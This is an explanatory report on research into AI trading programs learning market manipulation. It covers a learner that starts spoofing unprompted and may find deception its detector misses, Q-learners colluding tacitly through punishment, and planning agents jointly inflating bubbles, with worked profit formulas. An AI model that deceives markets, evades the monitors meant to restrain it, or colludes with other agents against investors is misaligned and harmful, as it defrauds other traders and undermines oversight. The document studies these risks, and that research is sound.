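| Honest hand-written rule | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learner unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Spoofing hand-written rule | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learner with all actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

After ten simulated days of practice, the learner that could use every action had learned to spoof without being told to. It occasionally lost very large amounts, probably because other traders accepted its false orders before it could cancel them.

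The last two rows show attempts to prevent this. One multiplied the program's reward for a profitable trade by 1 minus the detector score, so a gain of $100 with a score of 0.9 counted as $10. The other made the program less likely to choose an action that would raise the score. Each method cut the score by at least 90% and the profit by about two thirds.

The remaining profits are suspicious. Both guided learners earned about 40 times as much as the honest rule, and the fast traders lost about 50 times as much as they did in the market with the honest rule. A wider choice of actions may explain some of these differences. But the learners may also have found a form of deception that the detector misses, because it uses only the type and direction of each message, not its size or price. Byrd acknowledges that such guidance can only inhibit behavior that the detector recognises.

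### Whether real order books reward spoofing

These experiments don't show whether manipulation would also be profitable in real markets. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (November 2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas studied this question by working out what any program would do if it found the most profitable strategy. They derived conditions under which that strategy includes spoofing and checked those conditions against data from the Nasdaq exchange. They did not train a program on live trades.

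The trader in their model is a market maker. At each step it can place a small order at the best price, place a large one that it cancels before the next step, trade immediately, or do nothing. Its reward is

change in wealth − a × q²

where q is the number of units it holds (or owes) and a is its aversion to holding them. No single action is spoofing. Spoofing occurs when a large buy order at one step is followed by a sell order at the next, or the reverse.

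That sequence is profitable because traders react to the balance of the order book. In April 2023, an order to sell Cisco shares at the best price had a 6.7% chance of trading within five seconds when sell orders dominated the book, 10.1% when the book was balanced, and 17.7% when buy orders dominated. A market maker that wants to sell can therefore find a buyer sooner by first making the book look full of buyers.

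Cartea and colleagues proved that if the chances of trading follow this pattern on both sides of the book, the best strategy includes spoofing for some values of a. All six stocks they examined met the conditions. The more willing the market maker is to hold shares, the more often it spoofs. A narrower gap between buying and selling prices reduces spoofing, because each completed pair of orders earns less.

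In some cases the market maker is better off if someone accepts the large order, because it can then quickly resell what it bought. These cases don't fit well with the American definition of spoofing, which requires an intent to cancel. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, calls all these strategies quote-based manipulation and reserves "spoofing" for cases where the market maker is better off if nobody accepts the large order.

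The trading data here are real, but the spoofing is calculated using a model. The main version of the model assumes that one large order always tips the balance of the order book, though a later extension assumes only that it makes this more likely. The model also assumes that other traders keep reacting to the book in the same way, however often they are misled.

### A round trip that pays for itself

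The fund in the previous section lost money on the shares whose price it pushed up, and profited only because it also held a contract tied to that price. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a trader with no such contract. The trader starts with no shares, trades 21 times and must end with none, which is called a round trip.

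Let v be the amount traded at a given step, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. The market price S and the price the trader actually pays or receives are

new S = old S + f(v) + σξ

trader's price = old S + κv

The function f is the lasting price impact of the trade. The term σξ is a random price change, whose typical size is the volatility σ. The last term, κv, is a temporary cost, because a larger order gets a worse price. The lasting impact of a purchase is

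f(v) = θv^δ

and a sale of the same size has the opposite effect. The exponent δ lies between 0 and 1, so the impact is curved: doubling an order less than doubles its effect on the price.

Following a definition that the economists Huberman and Stanzl gave in 2004, a market permits price manipulation (or "dynamic arbitrage") if some round trip has a positive expected profit. If q is the amount the trader holds after each step, the expected profit can be rearranged as

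expected profit = sum of f(v) × q − κ × sum of v²

The first sum is the trader's gain from moving the price of what it already holds. Each purchase makes the trader's earlier purchases more valuable, and each sale makes the remaining holding less valuable.

If the price impact were linear (δ = 1), the sales would lower the price exactly as far as the purchases had raised it, and every round trip would lose money with the study's values of θ and κ. With a curved impact, the trader can buy in many small orders, which together raise the price a lot, and sell in a few large ones, which lower it much less.

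For a trader who makes n equal purchases of size x and then sells everything in T − n equal sales, the formula becomes

expected profit = Ax^(1+δ) − Bx²

where

A = (nθ/2) × [(n + 1) − (T − n − 1) × (n/(T − n))^δ]

B = κnT/(T − n)

and the best size of purchase is

x = ((1 + δ)A/(2B))^(1/(1−δ))

Tsaknaki and colleagues set T at 21, δ at 0.1, θ at 0.0001 and κ at 0.0003. Trying every possible n shows that 18 purchases and 3 sales are best. Then A is 0.01495, B is 0.0378, and x is 0.184:

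| | 18 purchases | 3 sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of each | 0.184 | 1.101 |
| Effect of each on the price | +0.000084 | −0.000101 |
| Total effect on the price | +0.00152 | −0.00030 |
| Average market price, compared with the start | +0.00072 | +0.00142 |

Each sale is six times as large as a purchase but moves the price only 1.2 times as far. The trader buys 3.3 units in all and sells them for 0.0007 more per unit, a gain of 0.0023. After the temporary cost of 0.0013, the expected profit is 0.0010.

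This theoretical example assumes that the trader knows the exact curve and that nobody in the market responds to what the trader is doing. Real traders have to estimate the curve or learn from experience.

### When the learner beats the formula

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared those two approaches. One trader had the equations but not the values of θ, κ and δ. It estimated these from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders and used the estimates to calculate the best strategy. The other trader was a reinforcement learning program that had none of the equations. One neural network chose how much to trade and another estimated future reward. The program's only inputs were the time, its holding and the price, and it trained on 500 round trips.

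The table shows the average profit over 1,000 test round trips, in units of 0.0001. Each figure for the estimated model averages 100 repetitions of the whole procedure. The final column shows the best strategy with two trade sizes, using the true numbers.

| Volatility σ | Learner | Model from 500 orders | Model from 5,000 orders | True numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 13 |
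| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 32 |

At the intermediate volatility, the learner did better than the estimated model, even when the model had ten times as much data. The learner's profit was small but statistically significant. The model's profit from 5,000 orders differed significantly from zero in only 5% of repetitions, about the rate expected by chance.

At the lowest volatility, 5,000 orders were enough to estimate the curve well, and the model earned more than twice as much as the learner. With only 500 orders, the model still lost heavily because estimation errors led it to trade far too much.

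At the highest volatility, neither approach worked. The learner's average of 11 is indistinguishable from zero, even though it is the learner's highest. The formula for expected profit does not include σ, so the opportunity was still there, but it was much harder to find. For the strategy with 18 purchases and 3 sales, random price changes typically shift the result of one round trip by about 0.15, which is 140 times the expected profit. Even a trader using the right strategy would need around 80,000 round trips before the average profit was twice its standard error, compared with about 1,100 at the lowest volatility.

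Tsaknaki and colleagues derived the highest noise level, 0.0168, from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. It is their estimate for the whole time a typical large order takes, but the simulation applies it to each of the 21 steps. Spread over the steps, it would be 0.0168/√21, or about 0.0037, which is close to the intermediate level where the learner succeeded. The result at the highest level is therefore weak evidence that real markets are too noisy for this kind of manipulation.

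A bigger doubt is how much the program discovered. After training, it bought at each of the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last. It had to make that final sale because the rules required it to finish with no shares. It bought first because of the reward, which, as printed in the paper, counts the price times the amount bought as a gain, although a purchase costs money. When the researchers reversed the sign, the program sold first and bought at the end.

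In this model, buying at any steady rate below about 0.137 units per step makes money if one large sale follows. So the program mainly had to learn to trade in small amounts, and it did that well. Its average profit at the two lower volatilities was 0.0005, which equals the formula's maximum for 20 equal purchases followed by one sale.

### From simulation to market

The profit from a round trip depends strongly on the assumed price impact curve. With δ at 0.1, an order ten times as large moves the price only 26% further. If price impact instead grew with the square root of order size, as in Kohli's simulation of AI advisers, δ would be 0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, the best profit from two trade sizes would fall from 0.0010 to about 0.00006. The model also treats price impact as permanent, and the profit would be smaller if part of the rise faded before the trader sold.

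The model has no exchange fees either. A fee of about 0.00016 per unit traded would eliminate the profit from the 18 purchases and 3 sales, although a trader could still earn a little by trading less.

Learning in a live market would be expensive because a new program has to try bad trades to find out that they are bad. The program in the study could trade up to 15 units at a time. If it began by choosing amounts at random, the temporary cost alone would average about 0.47 per round trip, roughly 450 times the profit it might eventually make. A firm would therefore probably train the program in a simulator first, where bad trades lose no real money. But the program would then learn the price impact that the simulator's designers assumed, and a manipulation that works there may fail on an exchange.

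The victims in these experiments also never adapt. The fast traders in Byrd's market kept relying on the order book, although they lost an average of more than $750,000 a day when the unconstrained learner was trading. A real firm would have switched its program off or stopped using that signal. If many traders did the same, the differences in the Nasdaq data would shrink, and spoofing would pay less. Exchanges and regulators also watch for suspicious orders, and a fine can make manipulation unprofitable, as the grid experiment showed.

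Some features of real markets make manipulation more attractive than it is in the simulations. A trader may hold options that gain more from a price move than it costs to cause the move. Real markets also contain programs that react predictably. The program that sold futures in the flash crash of May 2010 based its selling rate on trading volume, regardless of price. A learning program could profit from such a rule without having an explicit model of it.

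Officials have not quantified the risk. In a November 2025 speech, *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability* (Cook, 2025), Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook called it a "troubling possibility" that AI trading systems could learn to manipulate markets, citing work by Cartea and colleagues as evidence. She also reported the view of some researchers that the likelihood of a different risk, tacit collusion between algorithms, is "very small" because traders have strong reasons to use different strategies. Cook mentioned a possible obstacle to learned manipulation. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange requires its members to be able to explain and reproduce everything their algorithms do, which may keep some AI systems from placing orders directly.

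In the Bank of England committee's scenario, a program would have to do more than in any of these experiments. It would need to hold positions that gain in a crisis, trade on a scale that could help cause one, and learn from enough crises to connect them with its own orders. Spoofing gives a program feedback within seconds, thousands of times a day, but crises are years apart, so a program that learned only from live trading would have very few examples. It could learn from many more in a simulator that generated crises and let the program's own trades cause them. Firms have a good reason to build such simulators, which is to test how their programs would cope with a crash.

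## How AI traders can coordinate without an agreement

In most experiments on learned manipulation, a single program learned while the other traders followed fixed rules. When several programs learn in the same market, each also learns from the effects of the others' trades. They may then collude tacitly, keeping profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated Q-learning programs that set shop prices, and found that the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them.

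Colluding seems harder for traders on an exchange than for shops, because a shop can look up a rival's price, while a trader sees only a market price set by many people's orders. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learners could collude anyway.

### Why informed traders gain by holding back

Suppose an asset is usually worth $100, and two traders know that today it is worth $112. Each share they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price. They can compete, or they can act as a cartel and buy less so that the price stays lower:

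| What the traders do | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compete | 400 each | $108.00 | $1,600 each |
| Both act as a cartel | 300 each | $106.00 | $1,800 each |
| One breaks ranks | 450 and 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

If there are n traders, the gap between the true and the usual value is d, and each share bought raises the price by λ, then each trader buys d/((n + 1)λ) shares when competing and d/(2nλ) shares when in a cartel.

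The cartel is unstable because either trader can earn an extra $225 by buying more. But if both then go back to competing, each earns $200 a round less than in the cartel. One round of competition would not deter a trader from buying more, but two would, even if the trader values each later round's profit 5% less than the one before.

The traders still need to notice when someone has stopped holding back. In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described a solution called a price-trigger strategy. Each trader holds back as long as the price stays near the level expected when everyone holds back. If the price moves too far from that level, they all compete for a while before holding back again.

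### The simulated market

Dou and colleagues started from a famous 1985 model by Albert Kyle, in which a market maker tries to infer an asset's value from the orders that arrive. In the baseline version of their market, each period goes like this:

1. A new asset appears, such as an option that is about to expire. Two speculators know exactly what it will pay.
2. Each speculator places an order without seeing the other's.
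3. A noise trader buys or sells a random amount, for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.
4. The market maker sees only the sum of these orders and sets a price. It tries to avoid holding the asset itself and, to some extent, to price it accurately. It learns how to do this from the last 10,000 periods.
5. Other investors buy if the price is below the asset's usual value and sell if it is above. Dou and colleagues call them information-insensitive, and have in mind small investors who trade on chart patterns and institutions that want to hedge a short-term risk.
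6. The asset pays its true value, and each speculator's program corrects one cell of its Q-table.

Each program chooses from 15 order sizes based on the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. With 10 possible values and 31 price levels, its table has 46,500 cells.

The programs never learned that they had an opponent. Training ended only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. Dou and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

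They measured collusion as

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

so Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 in a perfect cartel. In the baseline market with little noise, Δ averaged about 0.75. That sounds like a great deal, but the speculators earned only about 10% more than under competition. The reason is that two traders have little to gain from colluding. In the example above, even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than two competitors.

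Larger groups have more to gain from colluding, since a cartel of nine would earn 2.8 times as much as nine competitors, but they find it harder to do. When Dou and colleagues raised the number of speculators from two to nine, the collusion measure Δ fell from four speculators onwards.

In the study, more collusion went with less accurate prices and lower liquidity. In the example, a Δ of 0.75 corresponds to each trader buying 350 shares, so the price stops at $107. That is $5 below the true value, compared with $4 under competition. The information in prices, measured in the study as the variance of the speculators' orders divided by the variance of the random orders, would be 23% lower than under competition.

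In the baseline market, collusion lowers liquidity but hardly changes the price impact of a trade. Dou and colleagues measure liquidity by how little of a random order the market maker has to take on. By their price formula, a Δ of 0.75 lowers this measure by about 30%. Price impact hardly changes because other investors absorb almost every order whether or not the speculators collude.

### Punishment in calm markets

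When there was little noise, the programs learned something very close to a price-trigger strategy. Random orders in this version were typically less than a thousandth the size of a speculator's order, so an unusually large price move almost always meant that a speculator had traded too much.

Dou and colleagues tested the trained programs in three ways. They first added a surprise order that moved the price against the speculators. When this order was 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the programs did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both programs traded aggressively in the next period, to about the same degree in each case. They were still slightly more aggressive than usual one period later.

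Next, the researchers forced one program to place a larger order than it had learned to. It earned more in that period, at the other's expense. In the following period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

In the final test, the programs had no access to the previous price. They no longer learned to punish, and Δ fell to zero. This is the best evidence that the extra profit came from reacting to past prices.

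A program can learn this without any concept of a rival, a threat or an offence. During early training, when both programs choose mostly at random, large orders pay well, so they get high Q-values. Later, both programs almost always place large orders and earn little, so those values fall. Eventually, small orders have the higher Q-value after a moderate price move. Both programs then place small orders, which leads to another moderate price move and more small orders. After a big price move, large orders remain the best choice because the other program places them too.

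Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence". In their results, it prevailed only while random orders were no larger than about 1% of the speculators' combined orders, and most real markets probably have much more random trading than that. It also needs many information-insensitive investors. Without them, the market maker concentrates on working out the true value, and speculators have to trade so cautiously to protect their knowledge that they can no longer tell from prices who has stopped colluding.

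### Shared timidity in noisy markets

In the noisy version, random orders were more than a third the size of the speculators' combined orders, which made past prices almost useless for detecting a rival's large order. The speculators still earned about 10% more than under competition, because both had learned to trade too cautiously.

The cause resembles the hot stove effect, which made Q-learners leave a fund too readily after a few bad results. Suppose a noise trader in the example above buys 500 shares, raising the price by another $5. This costs a speculator $2,000 on an order of 400 shares but $1,500 on an order of 300. A random sale of 500 shares brings gains of the same size, so the gains and losses from luck should cancel out over time.

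The effects of good and bad luck don't cancel out, because a program that stops placing large orders after bad luck never corrects its low estimate of their value, whereas after good luck it keeps placing them until its estimate falls to the true value. The bias is strongest for large orders because their results vary most. In the fund experiment, this bias left all the investors worse off, but here each speculator gains when the other avoids large orders.

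Dou and colleagues again forced one program to place a larger order, which earned it more at the other's expense. This time the other program did not react. The first program returned to its old order in the next period, even though the other would not have punished it for continuing. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity".

Giving future profits more weight increased collusion in the calm market but had little effect in the noisy one. This fits the two mechanisms, because punishment deters a program only if it gives weight to later profits. Δ was lowest at intermediate levels of noise, where prices were too noisy for reliable punishment but not noisy enough to make the programs trade very cautiously.

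Market makers can develop a similar bias. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo had Q-learning market makers compete for customers on price. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a set of slides on the study by Dou and colleagues, Yang reports that these market makers did not undercut one another, so customers paid more than they would have under full competition. The programs had no memory of past prices, so they could not have been punishing each other. Yang takes the result as further evidence that Q-learners prefer safe options when outcomes are noisy.

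That preference can also make markets more stable. In currency-crisis simulations that Yang describes in the same slides, Q-learning speculators were less likely to attack the currency, which prevented crises.

### Who pays the speculators

Dou and colleagues report average gains and losses per period for four markets. Market makers roughly broke even in all of them.

| Market | Each of two speculators | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
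| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little noise | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| Much noise | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Extreme noise | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few information-insensitive investors | +0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses come from trading against speculators who know the asset's true value, and collusion adds only a small part. With the same settings, two competing speculators would earn about 49 each, so the other investors in the calm market would lose about 98 instead of 108.

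These losers could include the public, since the information-insensitive group represents pension funds and small investors, among others. But the speculators place genuine orders and only trade less than they would if they were competing, so they do not mislead these investors.

### Traders that plan a bubble together

In that market every asset expires after one period, so nobody can buy it now and sell it later at a higher price. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), a follow-up by the same three economists, removes this restriction. Its market also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but only within limits.

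The speculators also use a more advanced kind of learning than ordinary Q-learners, which react to the results of their past actions. These programs have an explicit planning module that predicts how a trade now will change the conditions for later trades.

A simplified example shows how such traders could profit from a bubble. A share is worth $100, and its price again moves by one cent per share traded, but each trader now pays or receives the average price during its order.

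1. Two speculators buy 300 shares each. The price rises from $100 to $106, and they pay $103 on average.
2. Positive-feedback investors see the rise and buy 300 shares. The price reaches $109, and they pay $107.50 on average.
3. The speculators sell all 600 shares. The price falls to $103, and they receive $106 on average, for a combined profit of $1,800.
4. The positive-feedback investors see the fall and sell their 300 shares. The price returns to $100. They receive $101.50 on average and lose $1,800.

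The speculators' profit comes entirely from the investors who followed the price. If Q is the number of shares the speculators buy together, and r is the loop gain, counting only one round of followers, then

profit = rλQ²

In this case r is 0.5. If arbitrageurs sold more than the followers bought, r would be negative and the speculators would lose money. The formula also shows why speculators would want to act together. One who bought 300 shares alone would earn $450, but two who each bought 300 at the same time would earn $900 each.

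In the study's simulations, the speculators learned to coordinate without communicating. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a pattern that starts with a real rise in the asset's value. The speculators buy together, push the price well above the new value, and then sell until it falls back to that value. They can also do the reverse, pushing a falling price too low and then buying back. Ordinary Q-learners did not produce the same pattern. Goldstein's slides for the ECB describe the fall after a bubble as a crash-like reversal.

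Dou reports that the planning speculators settle on these destabilising strategies when positive-feedback investors respond strongly to price changes. This fits the example, in which profits are proportional to r.

### Why the plan could fall apart

Such a bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Dou names two obstacles, and the example makes both easier to understand.

One is the temptation to leave early. When the price reaches $109, both speculators hold 300 shares. If they sell together, each receives $106 a share. If one sells just before the other, the first receives $107.50 a share and the second $104.50. The early seller's profit rises from $900 to $1,350, and the late seller's falls to $450. The plan therefore suits both at the start but not once the bubble is large. If each expects the other to leave early, both may sell before the followers arrive, so that no bubble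 forms.

The other obstacle is weak punishment. Speculators can punish a trader who abandons the shared strategy by selling heavily while that trader still holds overpriced shares. The trader can lose a lot this way in a large bubble, but if they abandon the strategy so early that no large bubble forms, the price stays near the true value and they have little to lose.

The programs overcame these obstacles with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. In the earlier study, one revealing price was enough to end the restraint for a while. A bubble has to last through several stages, so the programs presumably need a combination of price conditions to cover both the build-up and the exit. Goldstein writes that the mechanism resembles the simpler price trigger but is harder to sustain.

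This study provides the closest evidence that AI could manipulate the public through feedback loops. In it, several programs learn to start a feedback loop together, and they keep doing it because it is profitable. Mizuta's program also profited from trend followers, but it was a single trader following a fixed timetable.

### What the researchers mean by manipulation

Goldstein defines manipulation as trading that pushes a price up or down and then lets it reverse, at the expense of investors who follow the price. The definition does not require false statements, cancelled orders or intent. Whether such trading is legally manipulation depends on the same disputes over genuine trades and artificial prices that arise in the Jane Street case.

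The positive-feedback investors form a mistaken belief in a loose sense, since they treat a price rise as a reason to buy even though the speculators' orders caused part of it. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes them as the investors the speculators manipulate.

Feedback investors include professional funds that follow trends as well as some small investors who chase rising shares, so they are not the same group as the public. Someone who bought shares years ago and does not trade during the bubble has no lasting loss, because the price returns to the true value. Savers could lose indirectly if their pension fund follows trends, or if they need to buy near the top or sell after a price has been pushed too low. The simulation can't be used to estimate how many people are in that position, because it represents feedback investors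 as a type of trader and not as households.

### Whether this deserves the name collusion

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the commentator Aaron Brown (2025) objects that variants of "collusion" appear 322 times in the first study's 44 pages, although its abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Brown says that colluding means having a secret agreement, and that the word suggests wrongdoing. Fortune (2025) added to the confusion by writing that the programs form "price-fixing cartels", although no program in the study sets a price.

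Dou and colleagues define collusion by how traders behave. The traders must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short term by deviating, at a cost to the others. Economists have long studied tacit collusion in this sense, so the definition is less unusual than Brown suggests.

His objection is much stronger against the timid traders. Two human traders who dislike risk would also place small orders, earn more on average than bolder competitors, and meet both parts of the definition, but few people would call them a cartel. Dou and colleagues themselves compare the learning bias to risk aversion, and acknowledge that it may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' terminology. The punishing traders, by contrast, each hold back because of how the other will respond, and their extra profit disappears when they cannot observe past prices,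 which is not how a competitive market normally works.

### Long training and identical programs

Yang asks whether a trading firm would train its programs for so long, or have enough data to do so while market conditions keep changing. If each period lasted one second, 20 million periods would take more than three years of trading on a US exchange, and 50 billion would take more than 8,000 years.

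Dou and colleagues reply that firms need not train their programs in live markets. Hedge funds often train them in simulated markets first, where billions of periods require only computing time. That answers the objection about time, but rival firms would train their programs separately. The two speculators in the study learned against each other from the start, so each one's punishments fit the other's restraint. A program that has separately learned to hold back after moderate price moves may meet one that has learned a different strategy, and the two may fail to coordinate. The learning bias is more likely to survive separate training, because each program can learn to trade cautiously by itself.

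Similar programs would make coordination easier, and the speculators' programs were identical in the baseline experiments. Lisa Cook cited researchers who think tacit collusion is very unlikely because real traders have strong reasons to differ. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues write that identical programs help collusion but are not necessary for it. They add that firms might use similar programs if they build them on the same underlying models or buy them from the same supplier. They also ran simulations in which the speculators learn at different rates.

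### Rivals who refuse to hold back

High profits normally attract competitors. If the two traders in the first example each buy 350 shares, a third trader with the same information does best by buying 250. It earns $625 and halves the others' profits from $1,750 to $875 each. An outsider has a good reason to enter if it can find out what the asset is worth. Limited access to that information would protect collusion better than any strategy the programs learn.

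An existing competitor could also switch to a better algorithm that is not timid. The March 2025 version calls this improbable because the other firms would follow and all would end up with minimal profits, so they are better off keeping simple programs. This reply is weak because it assumes that firms would hold back for their shared benefit, which is what it needs to show. Each firm would still prefer to upgrade before the others do, the same temptation that makes a cartel unstable. Firms might resist it if they expected rivals to catch up immediately, but trading firms usually keep their methods secret, so a firm with a better program could profit from it for some time.

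Human traders might disrupt the pattern too. Goldstein describes early theoretical work in which AI is better at learning from prices, but people have sources of information that AI lacks and often keep an advantage. Human traders would not necessarily trade as cautiously as the programs, and they could trade against a bubble if they had enough money to wait for it to burst.

### Evidence from real markets

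All the results on AI collusion above come from simulations. Goldstein argues that they should carry over to real markets better than laboratory experiments on people do, because people may behave differently in a laboratory, while these programs cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. That is a fair point about the programs, but the real market would also need similar noise, competitors and followers for a result to carry over.

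Some AI trading systems are already in use. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. They also report that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, though his remark does not document a case. Goldstein explains that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot compare the profits of learning programs with those of other traders.

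The studies also don't establish whether AI trading does more harm than good. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton that the collusion study had identified one possible harm, and that it would take a broader investigation to find out whether AI makes prices more or less informative overall.

Researchers have found signs of collusion in price data without knowing how traders made their decisions. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that Nasdaq market makers avoided quoting many stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. If both the buying and the selling price are even eighths, the gap between them must be at least 25 cents, instead of 12.5. Such a regular pattern is easy to see once somebody looks for it, but timid trading by AI speculators would be much harder to recognise, because an outsider does not know what they knew about an asset's value or how much they would have bought under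 competition.

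## How markets, news and AI advice shape public mood

Most savers learn of a price move from a headline, a phone alert or a chatbot's answer rather than from an order book. The news may make them hopeful or frightened enough to trade, and their trades then move the price again. This loop is slower than the ones between trading programs, but it involves the public, so the fourth premise depends heavily on it.

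The loop gain is the product of the links in the chain. Suppose a 1% price rise brings a company 3% more news coverage, each extra 1% of coverage brings 0.5% more buyers, and each extra 1% of buyers lifts the price by 0.1%. Then

r = 3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

and an initial rise of 10% grows to about 11.8%. These numbers are invented, and researchers have measured only single links of the real chain. But the formula shows that AI raises the gain only if it strengthens a link. A program that does the same job faster leaves r unchanged, though it gives people less time to check a false report.

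### The steps that machines perform

The first link, from price to headline, is easiest to see on Polymarket, where journalists can quote the price of a bet as a probability. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) examined price jumps of at least five percentage points. In the three days after a jump, articles cited the odds about a third more often than normal for the same market. The jump may not be the cause, since an event that moves the odds may also make them more interesting to reporters. Only about 5% of the jumps came at a time when there was any relevant article.

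Traders used software to analyze news long before chatbots. By 2013 Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters were selling news feeds that scored words as good or bad for a share. Language models do this better. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4 headlines published after its training data ended, and its scores matched the market's first reaction on roughly 90% of days, though nobody could have traded on that reaction. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) compared six leading models and found large, systematic differences in how they reasoned from news to share prices.

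Machines also write some of what investors read. The Associated Press has published automatically written reports on company earnings since 2014, and private investors now use chatbots to write posts about shares. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues found that the adoption of AI in online financial discussion was followed by more trading and greater volatility. Excitement about a share could cause both the posts and the trading, so the finding is weak evidence that AI made investors more excitable.

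Ranking programs on social media determine which posts people see. The disinformation researcher Kate Starbird told NPR in *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025) that these systems spread rumours extremely quickly while corrections lag far behind.

AI advice is the newest of these influences on public mood. Industry surveys cited by Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) suggest that over half of adults in the US and the UK have used language models for personal financial advice, possibly more than consult a human adviser.

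### A false tweet in April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers posted on AP's Twitter account that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured. The Dow fell 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. AP quickly announced that the report was false, and by 1:18 the index had recovered. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500.

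Eric Hunsader of Nanex concluded that people probably sold first after the tweet and that programs built to follow the market then joined in (Gandel, 2013, *Tweet Retreat*). He found that the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas a program that trades on news normally needs only milliseconds. Many commentators instead blamed programs that read tweets. Some programs could do this, because a technology supplier had offered trading firms that ability since 2009.

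Others instead blamed automated trading. The founder of one brokerage told Dawn that the selling was too fast for people, and a research director argued that professional investors would have looked for a second source before selling. A third theory was that people only stopped buying for a moment, and that this triggered programs to sell. The question is still open because, as *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* explains, the event was very fast and the firms involved keep their algorithms secret. The tweet clearly started the fall and the denial ended it, but accounts of the part that automated traders played are mostly supposition.

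### A false tariff report in April 2025

On Monday, 7 April 2025, share prices were falling because of the tariffs that President Trump had announced the week before. CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) and NPR reconstructed how a false report of relief spread:

| New York time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 8:30 | Fox News asks Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, about a 90-day tariff pause. Hassett says the president will decide. |
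| 10:08 | Start of a ten-minute period in which share values swing by $2.4 trillion |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 1,000 followers, posts that Trump is considering a pause |
| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an account with more than 800,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats the post |
| 10:15 | The presenters on the business channel CNBC read the claim on air |
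| 10:19 | Reuters sends an alert, citing CNBC |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws the alert |

The White House soon denied the report, and prices fell again. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) put the whole swing at 8% in about 30 minutes. CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact, but Reuters took more than two hours to withdraw its alert.

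This is the clearest known example of the loop from price to headline and back. Before CNBC's presenters had a source, they saw shares jump and searched their screens for a headline that could explain it. The rise in prices helped put the rumour on television, which gave other investors a reason to buy. Prices also seem to have started moving before the first post that reporters could find. Hammer Capital said trading desks had been passing the headline around since 10:09, which would be consistent with that, but it never showed any proof.

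Journalists have mainly documented what people did that morning. NDTV's *This Is Madness* (2025) describes a head trader screaming the headline across a Manhattan trading floor. The S&P 500 gained over $2.5 trillion in seven minutes. Automated trading very probably played a large part in so fast a rise, but the news accounts contain no trading records to show how large. There is also no sign that AI wrote the rumour, which looks like a careless reading of a real interview.

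The price move was a reasonable response to the headline, even though the headline was wrong. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause on most of the tariffs, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day.

### A fictional crisis in February 2026

The third episode involved a fictional scenario rather than a false report. On Sunday, 22 February 2026, the small firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as a memo from June 2028. As Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it, AI has displaced so many office workers that US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. The imagined cause is a feedback loop in which companies replace staff with AI, the former staff spend less, and companies respond to weaker sales by buying more AI.

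The Citrini Research essay was presented as a "scenario, not a prediction", but it spread across trading desks and social media over the weekend, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. On Monday the Dow fell 1.7% and the S&P 500 fell 1%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested the drop may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

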